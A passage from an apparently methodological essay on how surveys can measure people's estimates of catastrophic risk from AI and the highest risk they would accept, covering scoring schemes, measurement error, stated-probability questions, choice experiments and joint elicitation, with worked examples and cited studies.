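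A flat fee removes this reason to lie but doesn't reward effort. The main alternatives therefore pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's.

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match, which discourages them from using knowledge the other person probably lacks. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which players label pictures. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An AI researcher with unpublished evidence of danger would have the same reason to leave it out of their estimate.

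*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for questions like extinction. The organisers choose forecasters with strong records, divide them at random into teams, and reward each team for how closely it predicts the median of the other team's judgments. The forecasters get feedback within days, instead of waiting until 2100 to see what happened. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully should do the same, because a careful estimate of the truth is a good guide to what other careful people will say.

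That reasoning fails if the forecasters agree beforehand to answer 1%, or if everyone settles on an obvious round number. Karger and colleagues want rules that make such strategies impractical. They concede that the method can check answers only against "intersubjective truth", not objective truth.

Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring improves forecasts. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people completed ten forecasting tasks and were paid a flat fee, paid for accuracy, or paid for predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Those who predicted the superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those on a flat fee and about as accurate as those paid for accuracy. But they may have trusted superforecasters to be close to the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to look for it than predicting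 the answers of a team of equals would. Lehmann also cites a 2025 study of low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcomes.

A more basic drawback of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting another team's forecast, whereas the acceptance rule uses the probability they believe themselves, however mistaken. Yampolskiy, whose own estimate is 99.99%, would expect to lose money by reporting it if he thought the other team would say 5%. Reciprocal scoring would therefore hide the differences in belief that the researcher wants to compare with people's tolerance for risk. Karger and colleagues also suggest asking people for both their own forecast and their prediction of the other team's. This keeps the two separate, but researchers can promptly reward only the prediction.

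The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, pays respondents both for their own answers and for predicting how many others will give each possible answer. They earn more when their predictions are accurate and when their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each respondent should expect their own view to be more common than the group predicts. The method needs a list of possible answers, so a survey would have to offer ranges such as 0–1% and 1–5%. It also needs many respondents, and they can still earn as much by coordinating on false answers.

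Researchers seldom explain the scoring to participants. They just tell them that honesty will earn them the most, and this claim alone seems to help. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give 77% of their earnings, while people making a real donation gave 44%. A third group was also asked about a hypothetical donation, but was told that truthful answers would maximise their rewards. They said 47%. This suggests the claim could help in surveys where people exaggerate to make a point. But the claim may be false, because truthful answers earn the most only if everyone else is truthful too. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using these schemes in practice.

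Asking people to predict what others believe can be a rough check on whether they report their own beliefs honestly. In the April 2023 poll, Americans guessed on average that 18% of the population thought human extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden this belief because it might make them look unhinged. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents may instead have overestimated how worried others are.

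Being good at predicting other people's opinions is little evidence that someone can estimate the real risk. FRI's 2022 tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast existential risks and predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the worst 20%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper treats this as a reason to favour low estimates, because people who predict their opponents well plausibly understand their arguments. People with typical views may also find typical views easier to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, since the best predictors' 1.1% is well below the experts' median of 6%, but understanding opponents' arguments doesn't show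 that a person can foresee extinction either.

### The probability that matters for speed

A question about pace calls for the added risk from speed, not for p(doom) itself. Let p(fast) and p(slow) be the catastrophe probabilities under faster and slower development, and let G be the expected gain from having the benefits sooner. Let D be the full difference in value between AI going well and catastrophe, which is B + L in the notation of the acceptance rule. A person should prefer speed if

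G > [p(fast) − p(slow)] × D.

The term in square brackets is the added risk from speed. Suppose three people have the same values, with G = 10 and D = 1,000. Each would accept up to one percentage point of added risk.

| | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Added risk | Expected loss from speed | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | faster |
| Eli | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points | 15 | slower |
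| Fay | 6% | 8% | −2 points | −20 | faster |

Dana thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as Eli thinks it is, but wants it sooner because, in Dana's view, waiting would not make it safer. Fay thinks waiting would increase the danger, perhaps by letting less careful developers catch up. If the benefits B are worth 50 of the 1,000 units, all three have a threshold p* of 5%. Dana would then refuse AI altogether if that were possible, while Eli would accept it but want it to come slowly.

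This is a third explanation for stated tolerance, besides thinking catastrophe is unlikely and valuing the benefits highly. None of the 2023 survey's wordings of the extinction question mentions the pace of AI progress, so the answers can't show how much risk respondents think faster progress adds, even when combined with the survey's separate question about which rate of progress would be best.

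FRI has proposed a type of question that could do this. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, recommends asking how likely an event is if society follows one policy or another, and using the answers in a cost-benefit calculation. To apply this to the speed of AI development, researchers would describe two paces and ask respondents for the probability of catastrophe under each. They would also have to specify whether rivals slow down too, since Dana and Fay may be assuming that they won't.

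Small differences in probability are hard to record. Rounding to the nearest 1% would turn Eli's 0.5% into either 0% or 1%, making the added risk either 2 percentage points or 1 percentage point. If the added risk were recorded as 1 point, Eli would appear indifferent to speed. If asked how many times in 1,000 a catastrophe would happen at each pace, Eli could answer 20 and 5.

### What random error does to the link with tolerance

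Rounding, guessing and inattention all add error to a stated probability. Suppose a researcher measures tolerance on a numerical scale and fits a straight line showing how much it changes with each unit of belief, measured in log-odds. If errors in stated belief are random and unrelated to either true belief or tolerance, then on average

measured slope = true slope × true variance/(true variance + error variance).

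Measurement error spreads out people's stated beliefs without a matching spread in their tolerance for risk, so the line relating tolerance to belief becomes flatter. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. If true beliefs have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 2, the slope shrinks to 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, of its true value. A true fall in tolerance of 0.30 per unit of log-odds would then look like a fall of 0.20.

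An error variance of 2 is large but not absurd for this subject. If errors follow a bell curve, a person who really believed 5% would answer between about 1.3% and 18% roughly two-thirds of the time. The share of the variation in tolerance that belief explains also shrinks by a third, say from 30% to 20%. A researcher who attributed all the remaining variation to preferences would then overestimate their influence. Attenuation may be one reason why Rethink Priorities found no robust link between expecting extinction and supporting regulation of AI, though there may be no such link.

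With a larger sample, researchers can estimate the flattened slope more precisely, but they need another method to correct it. One method is to ask the same people twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent and true beliefs haven't changed, the correlation between the answers estimates the fraction of the true slope that remains, and dividing the measured slope by that fraction recovers the true slope. The second interview should come soon after the first, because people sometimes change their minds. Over FRI's four-month tournament, the AI experts' estimate of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, although Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

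Other errors do not flatten the slope. If showing example odds lowered everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the slope would stay the same, but comparisons between a person's stated probability and their threshold would be badly wrong. Errors related to risk tolerance can exaggerate the link, for instance if people who dislike AI both overstate the probability of extinction and oppose faster development.

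People may also differ in how readily they give large percentages. FRI's forecasters who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. Karger thinks they may see the world as more fragile, but some may just favour bigger percentages. Such people might also give a bigger percentage when asked for the highest risk they would accept, which would make belief and tolerance seem to rise together. Asking them twice would not reveal this habit, because they would favour bigger percentages both times.

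## Measuring tolerance by telling people the risk

A survey can hold belief fixed by telling people what probability of catastrophe to assume. A question that does this is a *stated-probability design*. If everybody accepts the figure, any differences in their answers must come from their thresholds. Respondents 1 and 2, for example, would give different answers if told to assume 10%.

### Asking for the highest acceptable risk

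The most direct version has the respondent name the threshold:

> Suppose advanced AI would give everyone alive 20 more years of healthy life. There is also some chance that it would kill everyone. What is the highest chance, out of 1,000, at which you would still want it developed?

The researcher records one number. An answer of 20 in 1,000 means that p* is 2%, and the trade-off rate follows from

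L/B = (1 − p*)/p* = 0.98/0.02 = 49.

Small differences between answers can change the trade-off rate a lot. Someone who says 10 in 1,000 has a rate of 99, and someone who says 1 in 1,000 has a rate of 999. An answer of zero makes the rate infinite, which means no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-billion risk. Some people who answer zero may believe this, while others may only be objecting to the bargain.

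Few people have ever set a maximum risk for anything, so many will probably make up a figure on the spot. The question's wording could also affect these thresholds as strongly as it affected the public's estimates of extinction risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

### Asking for a yes or no at each risk

People find it easier to accept or refuse a particular offer. A researcher can describe the same 20 years of life, say that the chance of extinction is 1%, and ask whether the respondent would want the AI developed. The researcher then repeats the question at 5% and then 10% for those who say yes, or at 0.1% for those who say no.

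Such a ladder gives a range for each respondent. If someone says yes at 1% and no at 5%, their p* is between 1% and 5%, and their trade-off rate is between 19 and 99. Analysts who need a single value for p* can use the midpoint in log-odds, which is about 2.3%.

The starting point can influence the answers, because a respondent who first sees 5% may take it for a normal level of risk. Researchers can vary the starting point at random and check whether the results change. They can also ask each person about only one risk, chosen at random, which avoids the influence of earlier questions but reveals little about any one person. If 50% of those asked about a 1% risk accept it, and 20% of those asked about a 5% risk accept it, then about 30% of the population have thresholds between the two.

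In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) reports that half of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If respondents took the offer at face value, the highest risk the median respondent would accept was about 1%.

That is far below the 33% that Bostrom calculated for people who have 40 years left to live and could gain 20 more. Someone whose threshold is below 1% must consider the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Even if they placed no value on solving climate change, the catastrophe would have to be as bad to them as losing more than 1,980 years of their own life. So they must care about much more than their own survival, be very averse to risk, or doubt that they would get the benefits.

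On the other hand, half the sample did not refuse. Haggstrom guessed that an average person would not name even 1% as a risk they would accept for a far larger reward, a thousand-year life. The comparison is only suggestive, since people go along with a figure in a question more easily than they volunteer one.

Noetel also reports that 80% of the survey's respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Taken literally, this means those supporters value having AI ten years sooner at less than 4.5% of the difference in value between AI going well and catastrophe. The delay would remove an average of 0.45 percentage points of risk per year. By Barnett's arithmetic, a delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 0.8 points per year, so he would oppose this one even if he accepted both risk figures.

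Noetel gives more prominence to a comparison with flying. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. As a threshold, this would be 300,000 times lower than 1%. Yet if everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample expected aviation-level safety and did not refuse the 1% risk. These answers can be consistent, because people can demand that developers make AI as safe as an aeroplane and still accept a larger risk in exchange for 20 more years of life. The aviation answer is therefore a poor measure of p*. The 4,000-fold gap in Noetel's title compares the aviation standard with expert estimates of AI risk, so it does not depend on respondents' own beliefs about the danger.

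### Choosing between packages of risk and benefit

In a *choice experiment*, respondents choose between options that differ in several ways at once. The economists Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009) describe one about health in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*. In one question, respondents could choose a programme that cut the risk of diabetes from 10 to 9 in 1,000 for $12 a month, a programme that cut the risk of a heart attack from 40 to 36 in 1,000 for $17 a month, or neither.

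A question about AI could look like this:

| | Programme A | Programme B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra years of healthy life for everyone | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 3% | 1% | 0% |

The researcher records which option each person chooses, changes the numbers at random and asks again. To analyse the choices, the researcher gives each AI programme a value

V = a + b × years − c × risk,

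where risk is in percentage points, and gives "neither" a value of zero. The coefficient b measures how much each extra year adds, and c how much each point of risk takes away. The constant a covers anything else people like or dislike about AI, such as its effect on jobs.

Choices also depend on influences that the researcher doesn't observe. If these follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing option j is

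P(j) = exp(Vj)/[sum of exp(Vk) over all options k].

This is the *logit model*. The researcher uses the values of a, b and c that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a programme's risk rises by one percentage point and its benefit by Δ years. Its value stays the same if bΔ − c = 0, and so

Δ = c/b.

Dividing c by b therefore gives the number of extra years needed to offset one more point of risk. If b is 0.08 and c is 0.4, that is 5 years. With a at zero, programmes A and B both have a value of 0.4, so people would split evenly between them. Raising A's risk to 4% would cut its share to 40%, and adding five years would bring it back to 50%.

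The ratio means more than either coefficient alone. If people chose twice as erratically, b and c would both halve, but the ratio would still be 5.

A threshold also requires the constant. For a programme offering 20 years, the model predicts that a typical respondent will be indifferent between AI and "neither" when

a + 0.08 × 20 − 0.4 × risk = 0.

If a is zero, the threshold is 4%. If people dislike AI for other reasons and a is −0.8, the threshold is 2%, although they would still trade one point of risk for five years. A study that reported only the ratio would not show this difference.

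The calculation is slightly off, because benefits arrive only if catastrophe doesn't happen. The expected value is (1 − p)B − pL, or B − pL − pB, and the simple model omits the last term. Including it lowers the 4% threshold to 3.8%. The error grows with the stated risk, so a researcher asking about risks of 30% should add a term for risk multiplied by years.

These coefficients describe an average respondent, but trade-offs may vary widely. Half the population might want one extra year for each point of risk, and the other half might want fifty. To measure this variation, economists have asked people to make as many as 42 choices each and estimated a separate trade-off for every person, but people can lose focus during long questionnaires. In *Just Ask Them Twice*, Méango and Girsberger (2025) prove that two scenarios per person are enough to recover how trade-offs vary across the population.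 Their method applies to choices between two options and does not assume an extreme-value distribution. The researcher assigns the scenarios at random, and respondents give the percentage chance that they would choose each option.

### Why the benefits must be stated too

If a question states the risk but not the benefits, respondents have to estimate the benefits themselves. Suppose Gus and Hana both value an extra year of life at 1 unit and consider extinction a loss of 500. Gus expects AI to add 20 years to people's lives, so the highest extinction risk he would accept is 20/520, or 3.8%. Hana expects 2 years, so hers is 2/502, or 0.4%. A researcher who asked only for these percentages would think Gus was nearly ten times as tolerant of risk. If the question promised both of them 20 years, they would give the same answer.

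Researchers who study careers have the same difficulty. Méango and Girsberger give the example of a job-seeker who must choose between a public-sector and a private-sector job knowing only the wages. The job-seeker has to guess what else each job offers, so the choice reflects those guesses as well as any preference for one sector. Asking people for the percentage chance that they would choose each job lets them express uncertainty about the missing details, but it doesn't give everyone the same expectations.

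The problem is less serious when people share expectations. When Méango and Girsberger surveyed students at two highly selective universities in Côte d'Ivoire, most agreed that private-sector jobs paid better but were more stressful, and that public-sector jobs were more secure. Their preferences still varied widely, and because their beliefs were similar, that variation is easier to attribute to taste. There is no such agreement about the benefits of AI.

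People may value the same stated benefit differently. Solving climate change, the benefit in the Australian survey, is worth much more to someone who expects disastrous warming than to someone who expects clean energy to solve the problem anyway. Twenty years of healthy life is more precise, but the question should say who gets those years and how certain the years are if catastrophe doesn't happen. The question should also describe the future without AI, because someone who expects a nuclear war may accept a large risk from AI if they think the alternative is dangerous too.

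### When respondents use their own risk instead

The main weakness of these designs is that people may not believe the stated risk. Cameron and colleagues distinguish three responses to a scenario that conflicts with what someone already thinks. The person may accept the researcher's information, reject the scenario as unrealistic, or change some details to fit their own beliefs before answering. They call the last response *scenario adjustment*. For example, a man whose relatives developed heart disease at 50 may read that he would develop it at 70 but answer as though it would start at 50.

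A question about AI invites the same behaviour. Suppose Ivan privately puts the catastrophe probability at 0.5%, and a survey asks whether he would accept AI at a risk of 5%. He finds 5% hard to believe and averages the two figures in log-odds:

[log-odds(5%) + log-odds(0.5%)]/2 = (−2.94 − 5.29)/2 = −4.12.

This is a probability of about 1.6%. Ivan's true threshold is 2%, so he says yes. The researcher thinks Ivan has accepted a 5% risk and concludes that his threshold is at least 5%.

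Joy has the opposite problem. She would accept a risk of up to 10%, but her own estimate is 30%. She also averages the figures, acts on about 13% and says no.

| | Ivan | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | 0.5% | 30% |
| Stated risk | 5% | 5% |
| Risk acted on | 1.6% | 13% |
| Answer | accepts | refuses |
| True threshold | 2% | 10% |
| Threshold measured with a fine ladder | 7.7% | 2.8% |

The last row shows the stated risk at which each person would switch from yes to no if the researcher raised it in small steps and they kept averaging. Joy tolerates five times as much risk as Ivan but appears to tolerate less than half as much.

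More generally, suppose a person gives the stated risk a weight of w and their own estimate a weight of 1 − w. They switch at a stated risk s for which

log-odds(s) = log-odds(p*) + [(1 − w)/w] × [log-odds(p*) − log-odds(p)].

The final bracket is the person's margin for acceptance. If w is 1, the margin has no effect and the ladder measures the true threshold. With equal weights, the ladder measures the true threshold plus the whole margin, in log-odds. As w approaches zero, the answer depends almost entirely on whether the margin is positive, as it would in a poll that stated no risk.

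Scenario adjustment therefore makes sceptics look more tolerant of risk, and worried people more cautious, than they are. A researcher could find that people who think catastrophe is unlikely have high thresholds, even if belief and true tolerance were unrelated.

Choice experiments are partly protected against the influence of people's own risk estimates. Suppose people average the stated risk and their own estimate in percentage points. Their own estimate then adds the same amount to the risk of both AI programmes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, though it does affect whether they prefer either programme to "neither". The estimated trade-off is also wrong, because each extra point of stated risk adds only half a point to the risk people act on. In the earlier example, the estimate of c would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the researcher would conclude that 2.5 extra years could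 offset a point of risk when the true figure is 5.

### Evidence from health choices

Cameron and colleagues looked for scenario adjustment in answers from American adults, who together had considered 15,040 descriptions of an illness and a programme to reduce its risk. Each description gave the age at which the illness would begin. After each choice, the survey asked when the respondent would begin to "value highly" the benefits of each programme. The options ranged from "immediately" to "31 or more years from now", and also included "never".

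| Answer about when benefits would start | Descriptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the stated time | 4,133 | 27% |
| Earlier | 8,209 | 55% |
| Later | 1,542 | 10% |
| Never | 1,156 | 8% |

Nearly three-quarters of the answers differed from the scenario. That share probably overstates the problem, because someone who believed they would fall ill in 20 years could still value protection today. Cameron and colleagues say the question may not have been ideal.

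The table also concerns the timing of an illness, not its probability, so it cannot show how far people would adjust a stated risk of extinction. Cameron and colleagues expect choices involving risk and uncertain outcomes to be especially prone to adjustment, because people perceive these differently. That is a reason to check for it in surveys about AI, where people's own estimates of the risk vary widely.

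### Asking what people assumed

A researcher can check by asking a follow-up question, such as "When you answered, what chance of catastrophe did you have in mind?" If Ivan says 1.6%, the researcher can correctly conclude that his threshold is at least 1.6%, rather than at least 5%. Cameron and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Viscusi and Huber that similarly asked respondents to estimate the probability that a public programme would deliver its promised benefits.

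In a choice experiment, the correction can apply to every coefficient. For risk, the researcher replaces c with

c₀ + c₁ × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the risk a person assumed and the stated one. After estimating both numbers from everyone's choices, the researcher sets the gap to zero. The remaining coefficient, c₀, predicts how people would have chosen if they had believed the scenario.

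Cameron and colleagues made this kind of correction for the timing of illness. Without it, their estimates would have undervalued protection against immediate dangers and overvalued protection against distant ones. For a 45-year-old earning $42,000 a year, the correction raised the estimated value of a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of sudden death from $4.57 to $6.10 when the danger was immediate. When the danger was 20 years away, the correction lowered the estimate from $2.43 to a negative value, which they treat as zero.

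The correction relies on people knowing and honestly reporting what they assumed. Someone who has just accepted a 5% risk of extinction may later claim to have assumed a lower risk, to make the choice look reasonable. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: people's reported assumptions may depend on how much they already value the programme. The correction would then treat part of their preference as a mistaken belief and remove it.

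The model also has to predict what sceptics would do if they believed a risk they actually consider absurd, and it bases that prediction partly on the choices of people who found the risk plausible. The two groups may differ in other ways, including how much they expect from AI and how bad they think extinction would be.

### Making the stated risk believable

Explaining where the figure comes from may reduce scenario adjustment. A survey could ask people to imagine that an independent panel, including scientists who had previously disagreed about AI, had tested a system and agreed that the risk was 5%. Attributing the figure to a developer would probably convince few Australians, since Noetel reports that only 23% of them trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

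However, explanation has limits. Participants in the health survey went through 24 screens of preparation before their first choice, including a tutorial and questions to test their understanding, and most still gave a different time from the stated one. The tutorial taught them how to read the choices, so a fuller case for the stated times might have worked better. With AI, a detailed account of how a system could kill everyone may also make extinction seem worse, which would change L and therefore the threshold the researcher is trying to measure.

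Some people will reject the scenario however it is explained. A respondent who thinks nobody could know that the risk is 5% may choose "neither" every time and appear to have a threshold of zero. In the health survey, people who chose neither programme were asked why. Some answers, such as "I did not believe the programs would work", showed that they rejected the scenario. Others gave ordinary economic reasons, such as being unable to afford the programmes. A similar question in an AI survey could distinguish people who find a 1% risk unacceptable from those who don't believe the offer.

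A researcher who wants to know p* has to correct the answers by removing people's adjustments to the stated risk. Cameron and colleagues point out, however, that people may adjust claims in real markets too. A government that wants to predict the reaction to an official announcement of a 5% risk should leave the adjustments in, because many people would doubt the announcement as well.

Even when respondents fully believe a scenario, their choices are still hypothetical. Méango (2023), in *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices*, finds growing evidence that carefully designed questions often predict what people later do, but says concerns about systematic bias remain. His method for measuring the bias compares hypothetical answers with real decisions. Researchers can do this for migration or retirement, but they have no record of individuals deciding whether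 humanity should run a 5% risk of extinction.

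## Measuring both in one survey

*Joint elicitation* measures both sides of the acceptance rule by asking the same respondents for their own estimate of the danger and whether they would accept AI at a stated risk. Two separate polls are a poor substitute. Suppose one poll finds that 40% of people put the catastrophe probability above 5%, and another finds that 50% would refuse AI at a 5% risk. Anyone in both groups should refuse AI, because their estimate is above 5% and their threshold is below it. But we can't tell from the polls how many people are in both groups. The overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 40% of people. Méango and colleagues derive limits of this kind for separate datasets of hypothetical answers and real decisions, where researchers cannot match a person's answer to their decision.

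### The questionnaire

A joint survey has to cover risk, benefits, tolerance and policy. Here is a possible set of questions, with answers from an invented respondent, Kim.

| Question | Kim's answer |
|---|---|
| How many times in 1,000 would AI cause a catastrophe if companies develop it as fast as they now plan? | 40 |
| How many times in 1,000 if every country slows down and AI arrives ten years later? | 25 |
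| If AI goes well, how many years of healthy life will it add for most people? | 4 |
| Suppose it would add 20 years. What is the highest risk of catastrophe, out of 1,000, at which you would still want it? | 50 |
| What is the highest extra risk, out of 1,000, that you would accept to have AI ten years sooner? | 5 |
| Should companies develop AI at the planned pace, or never? | never |
| If somebody will develop it anyway, should they go faster or slower? | slower |

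All the questions must describe the same catastrophe over the same period. A ladder of yes-or-no offers could replace the two questions about the highest acceptable risk.

Kim's catastrophe probability is 4% at the planned pace. Her threshold looks higher, at 5%, but it applies to AI that adds 20 years of life, and she expects only 4. The odds at a person's threshold equal B/L, so if the benefit is proportional to the number of years, a fifth of the years means a fifth of the odds:

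(0.05/0.95)/5 = 0.0105.

This is a threshold of about 1.0%, well below 4%, so under the acceptance rule Kim should refuse, and she does. A researcher who left out the question about expected benefits would compare 5% with 4%, predict that she accepts, and wrongly conclude that she had contradicted herself. Proportionality is an assumption, but another threshold question offering 10 years would test it. If proportionality holds, the threshold odds should be half as large as they were for 20 years.

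Her answers about pace need a separate comparison. She thinks speed adds 15 in 1,000 to the risk but would accept an increase of only 5 in 1,000, so she should prefer slower development, and she says she does.

### Checking the answers against each other

Researchers can run the same check on every respondent by comparing whether p* is above or below p with the person's answer on whether to develop AI or never develop it. The answer about pace would not work for this check, because it depends on how much risk speed adds.

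A high rate of agreement may mean little. If 80% of people have a threshold above their estimate, and 80% accept AI, then 68% would pass the check even if the two were unrelated. It's more informative to fit a model of who accepts:

log-odds(accept) = k₀ + k₁ × log-odds(p*) − k₂ × log-odds(p).

If belief and threshold are all that matter and people report both accurately, k₁ equals k₂ and k₀ is zero. A negative k₀ would mean that people tend to refuse even when their estimate equals their threshold, perhaps because they worry about jobs or distrust AI companies. If k₂ were only half of k₁, either people's estimates would influence their policy preferences less than the rule requires, or the estimates would contain more random error, which flattens the slope.

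The size of a mismatch also helps to explain it. Someone with an estimate of 4% and a threshold of 5% could fail the check because of rounding. Someone with an estimate of 0.1% and a threshold of 10% who still refuses AI either misunderstood a question or has a reason the survey didn't cover. Researchers could find out which by asking an open question.

### Using people's own probabilities in a choice model

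In a choice experiment, the researcher sets the risks. Economists can also study real choices by replacing those stated risks with each person's own probabilities. Suppose person i thinks that option j will lead to outcome k with probability P(i,j,k). The option's value to that person is then

V(i,j) = sum over all outcomes k of [P(i,j,k) × u(k)],

where u(k) is the utility of the outcome. The survey supplies the probabilities, so the researcher can use people's choices to estimate the utilities.

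Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, separated women's beliefs about birth control from their preferences. She asked women how likely they thought outcomes such as pregnancy or a sexually transmitted disease were with each method, and combined their answers with the methods they used. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval were among the most important factors in their choices. The working paper version, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, reports that the women's expectations matched the real rates on average but varied widely between individuals. If Delavande had assumed that every woman held the average belief, she would have mistaken some of the differences in belief for differences in preference.

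Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, point out that her analysis covered only 100 women, 97 of whom already used modern contraception. They applied a similar model in Mozambique to women who were married or living with a partner and did not want a child within two years. Forty per cent of the women underestimated the chance of getting pregnant without contraception, and most underestimated how well hormonal methods work, often by a wide margin. According to the model, correcting the belief about pregnancy would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among the women who underestimated the risk, but correcting the belief about hormonal methods would barely change use, because that belief had little effect on the women's choices.

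AI surveys could produce a similar result. A person may overestimate p(doom) by 20 points without changing their view on speed, while a much smaller error about how much a slowdown would reduce the risk could reverse that view. In a model of pace, Kim's 1.5 points would be the added risk from speed. The researcher would use everyone's preferences about pace to estimate G, the gain from having the benefits sooner, and D, the value at stake in a catastrophe. If G adds 1.0 to the log-odds of preferring speed, and each point of added risk subtracts 0.5, a typical respondent would accept up to two points of added risk.

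Miller and colleagues also tested their model's predictions. They told the women that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Those who had given a lower figure for themselves raised it by 23.5 points on average, and the share who intended to use contraception in future rose by 4.4 points. The model predicted that a change in belief of that size would raise actual use by 4.8 points. The similarity is encouraging, although the survey result measures intention rather than use. Women who had started higher than 17 in 20 lowered their estimates without becoming less willing to use contraception, which a model with one fixed weight on pregnancy risk would not predict.

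These models usually assume that the probability a person gives an outcome does not depend on how bad they would find it. Méango and Girsberger note that this rules out beliefs partly shaped by wishes or fears. If people who dread extinction most also give it the highest probabilities, the model will count some of the effect of their dread as an effect of their beliefs, and so overstate how many people would change their minds if they learned that the risk was lower. Questions that state the risk help because the researcher can assign the risks at random, independently of people's fears.

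Food researchers have the same problem. Someone who pays extra for organic milk may care more about health than other shoppers do, or may just be more convinced that organic milk is healthy. Lusk, Schroeder and Tonsor (2014), in *Distinguishing beliefs from preferences in food choice*, used data from three experiments to show that accounting for beliefs can substantially change how the results are interpreted. Costanigro and Onozaka (2020), in *A Belief‐Preference Model of Choice for Experience and Credence Goods*, had people sort foods by quality in an online experiment and estimated their beliefs from the sorting. An AI survey could similarly have people rank AI, nuclear war and pandemics by how likely each is to cause human extinction. Ranking is easier than giving small percentages, but researchers can't compare a rank with a threshold of 2%.

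### Asking for choice probabilities

People are often unsure what they would choose, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show this. Méango and Girsberger surveyed 587 students in Côte d'Ivoire about five pairs of job offers, each with one public-sector job and one private-sector job. For each pair, students gave the percentage chance that they would choose each job. The two jobs in the first pair had the same pay, hours, chance of promotion and risk of dismissal. The median student gave the public job a 55% chance, but about 35% of students gave it between 15% and 45%, and about 36% gave it between 55% and 85%. Only 9% were certain which job they would choose.

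The researchers varied the wages and other conditions in the remaining pairs. They used the answers to estimate how much more a private employer would have to pay to make its job as attractive as an otherwise identical public one. A tenth of students valued the public job above the private one by at least 60% of the average public-sector wage, and another tenth valued it below the private one by at least 69% of that wage.

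The survey also asked what students believed about wages, promotion and dismissal in each sector, so the researchers could change one belief at a time. When they set each student's estimate of the risk of dismissal from a public job equal to their estimate for a private one, the value of the public job to most students fell by up to a fifth of the average wage. They couldn't do this as well for working hours, because the survey didn't ask what hours students expected and they had to use averages from another source.

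For AI, the questions would state a benefit and several levels of risk. Suppose Lena says there is a 70% chance that she would vote for AI at a 1% risk of catastrophe and a 40% chance at 5%. Her threshold is the risk at which she would be equally likely to vote for or against. If the log-odds of her voting for AI fall linearly as the log-odds of the risk rise, her threshold is 3.0%. A yes-or-no ladder would only have placed it between 1% and 5%, and would not have shown how gradually her support falls, which indicates that she is unsure.

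The number of scenarios each person should see depends on what the researcher wants to know. Méango and Girsberger's two per person are enough to estimate the spread of trade-offs across a population. But the consistency check compares each person's threshold with that person's own estimate, so it requires measuring each individual's trade-off. Méango shows that if people differ in several hidden traits, identifying where each person stands takes at least as many scenarios as there are traits. If people differ in how much they value extra years, dread extinction and dislike AI for other reasons, each person needs to see at least three scenarios.

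### Rating risks and benefits

Psychologists have a simpler method that needs no probabilities. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked American undergraduates to rate 50 risky activities, ten in each of five areas of life. The original list included bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. For each activity, students rated how likely they were to do it, how risky it seemed and how much benefit they expected. The researchers then fitted a regression for each student:

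likelihood = c + a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk.

The coefficient b measures a student's attitude to perceived risk. A student who goes bungee jumping because it seems safe can have the same b as one who stays at home because jumping seems deadly.

| Area | Expected benefit (a) | Perceived risk (b) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.20 | −0.28 | 42% |
| Health and safety | 0.27 | −0.10 | 50% |
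| Recreational | 0.38 | −0.16 | 50% |
| Ethical | 0.32 | −0.21 | 50% |
| Social | 0.20 | −0.11 | 36% |

By these averages, one more point of perceived risk cancels 1.4 points of expected benefit in financial decisions but only about 0.4 points in decisions about health and safety. When the researchers combined all 50 activities, perceived risk significantly reduced willingness for about nine in ten students. Hardly anyone was attracted to risk as such, and students who seemed to seek it mostly thought the activities were safe or very rewarding. Men were more willing than women to take risks in every area except the social one. They saw less risk and expected more benefit, but their coefficients did not differ significantly from women's.

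Weber and colleagues also cite research which found that entrepreneurs took risks because they were too optimistic about them, not because they liked risk more than other managers did. An outsider who judged the risks more realistically would have thought the entrepreneurs were daring.

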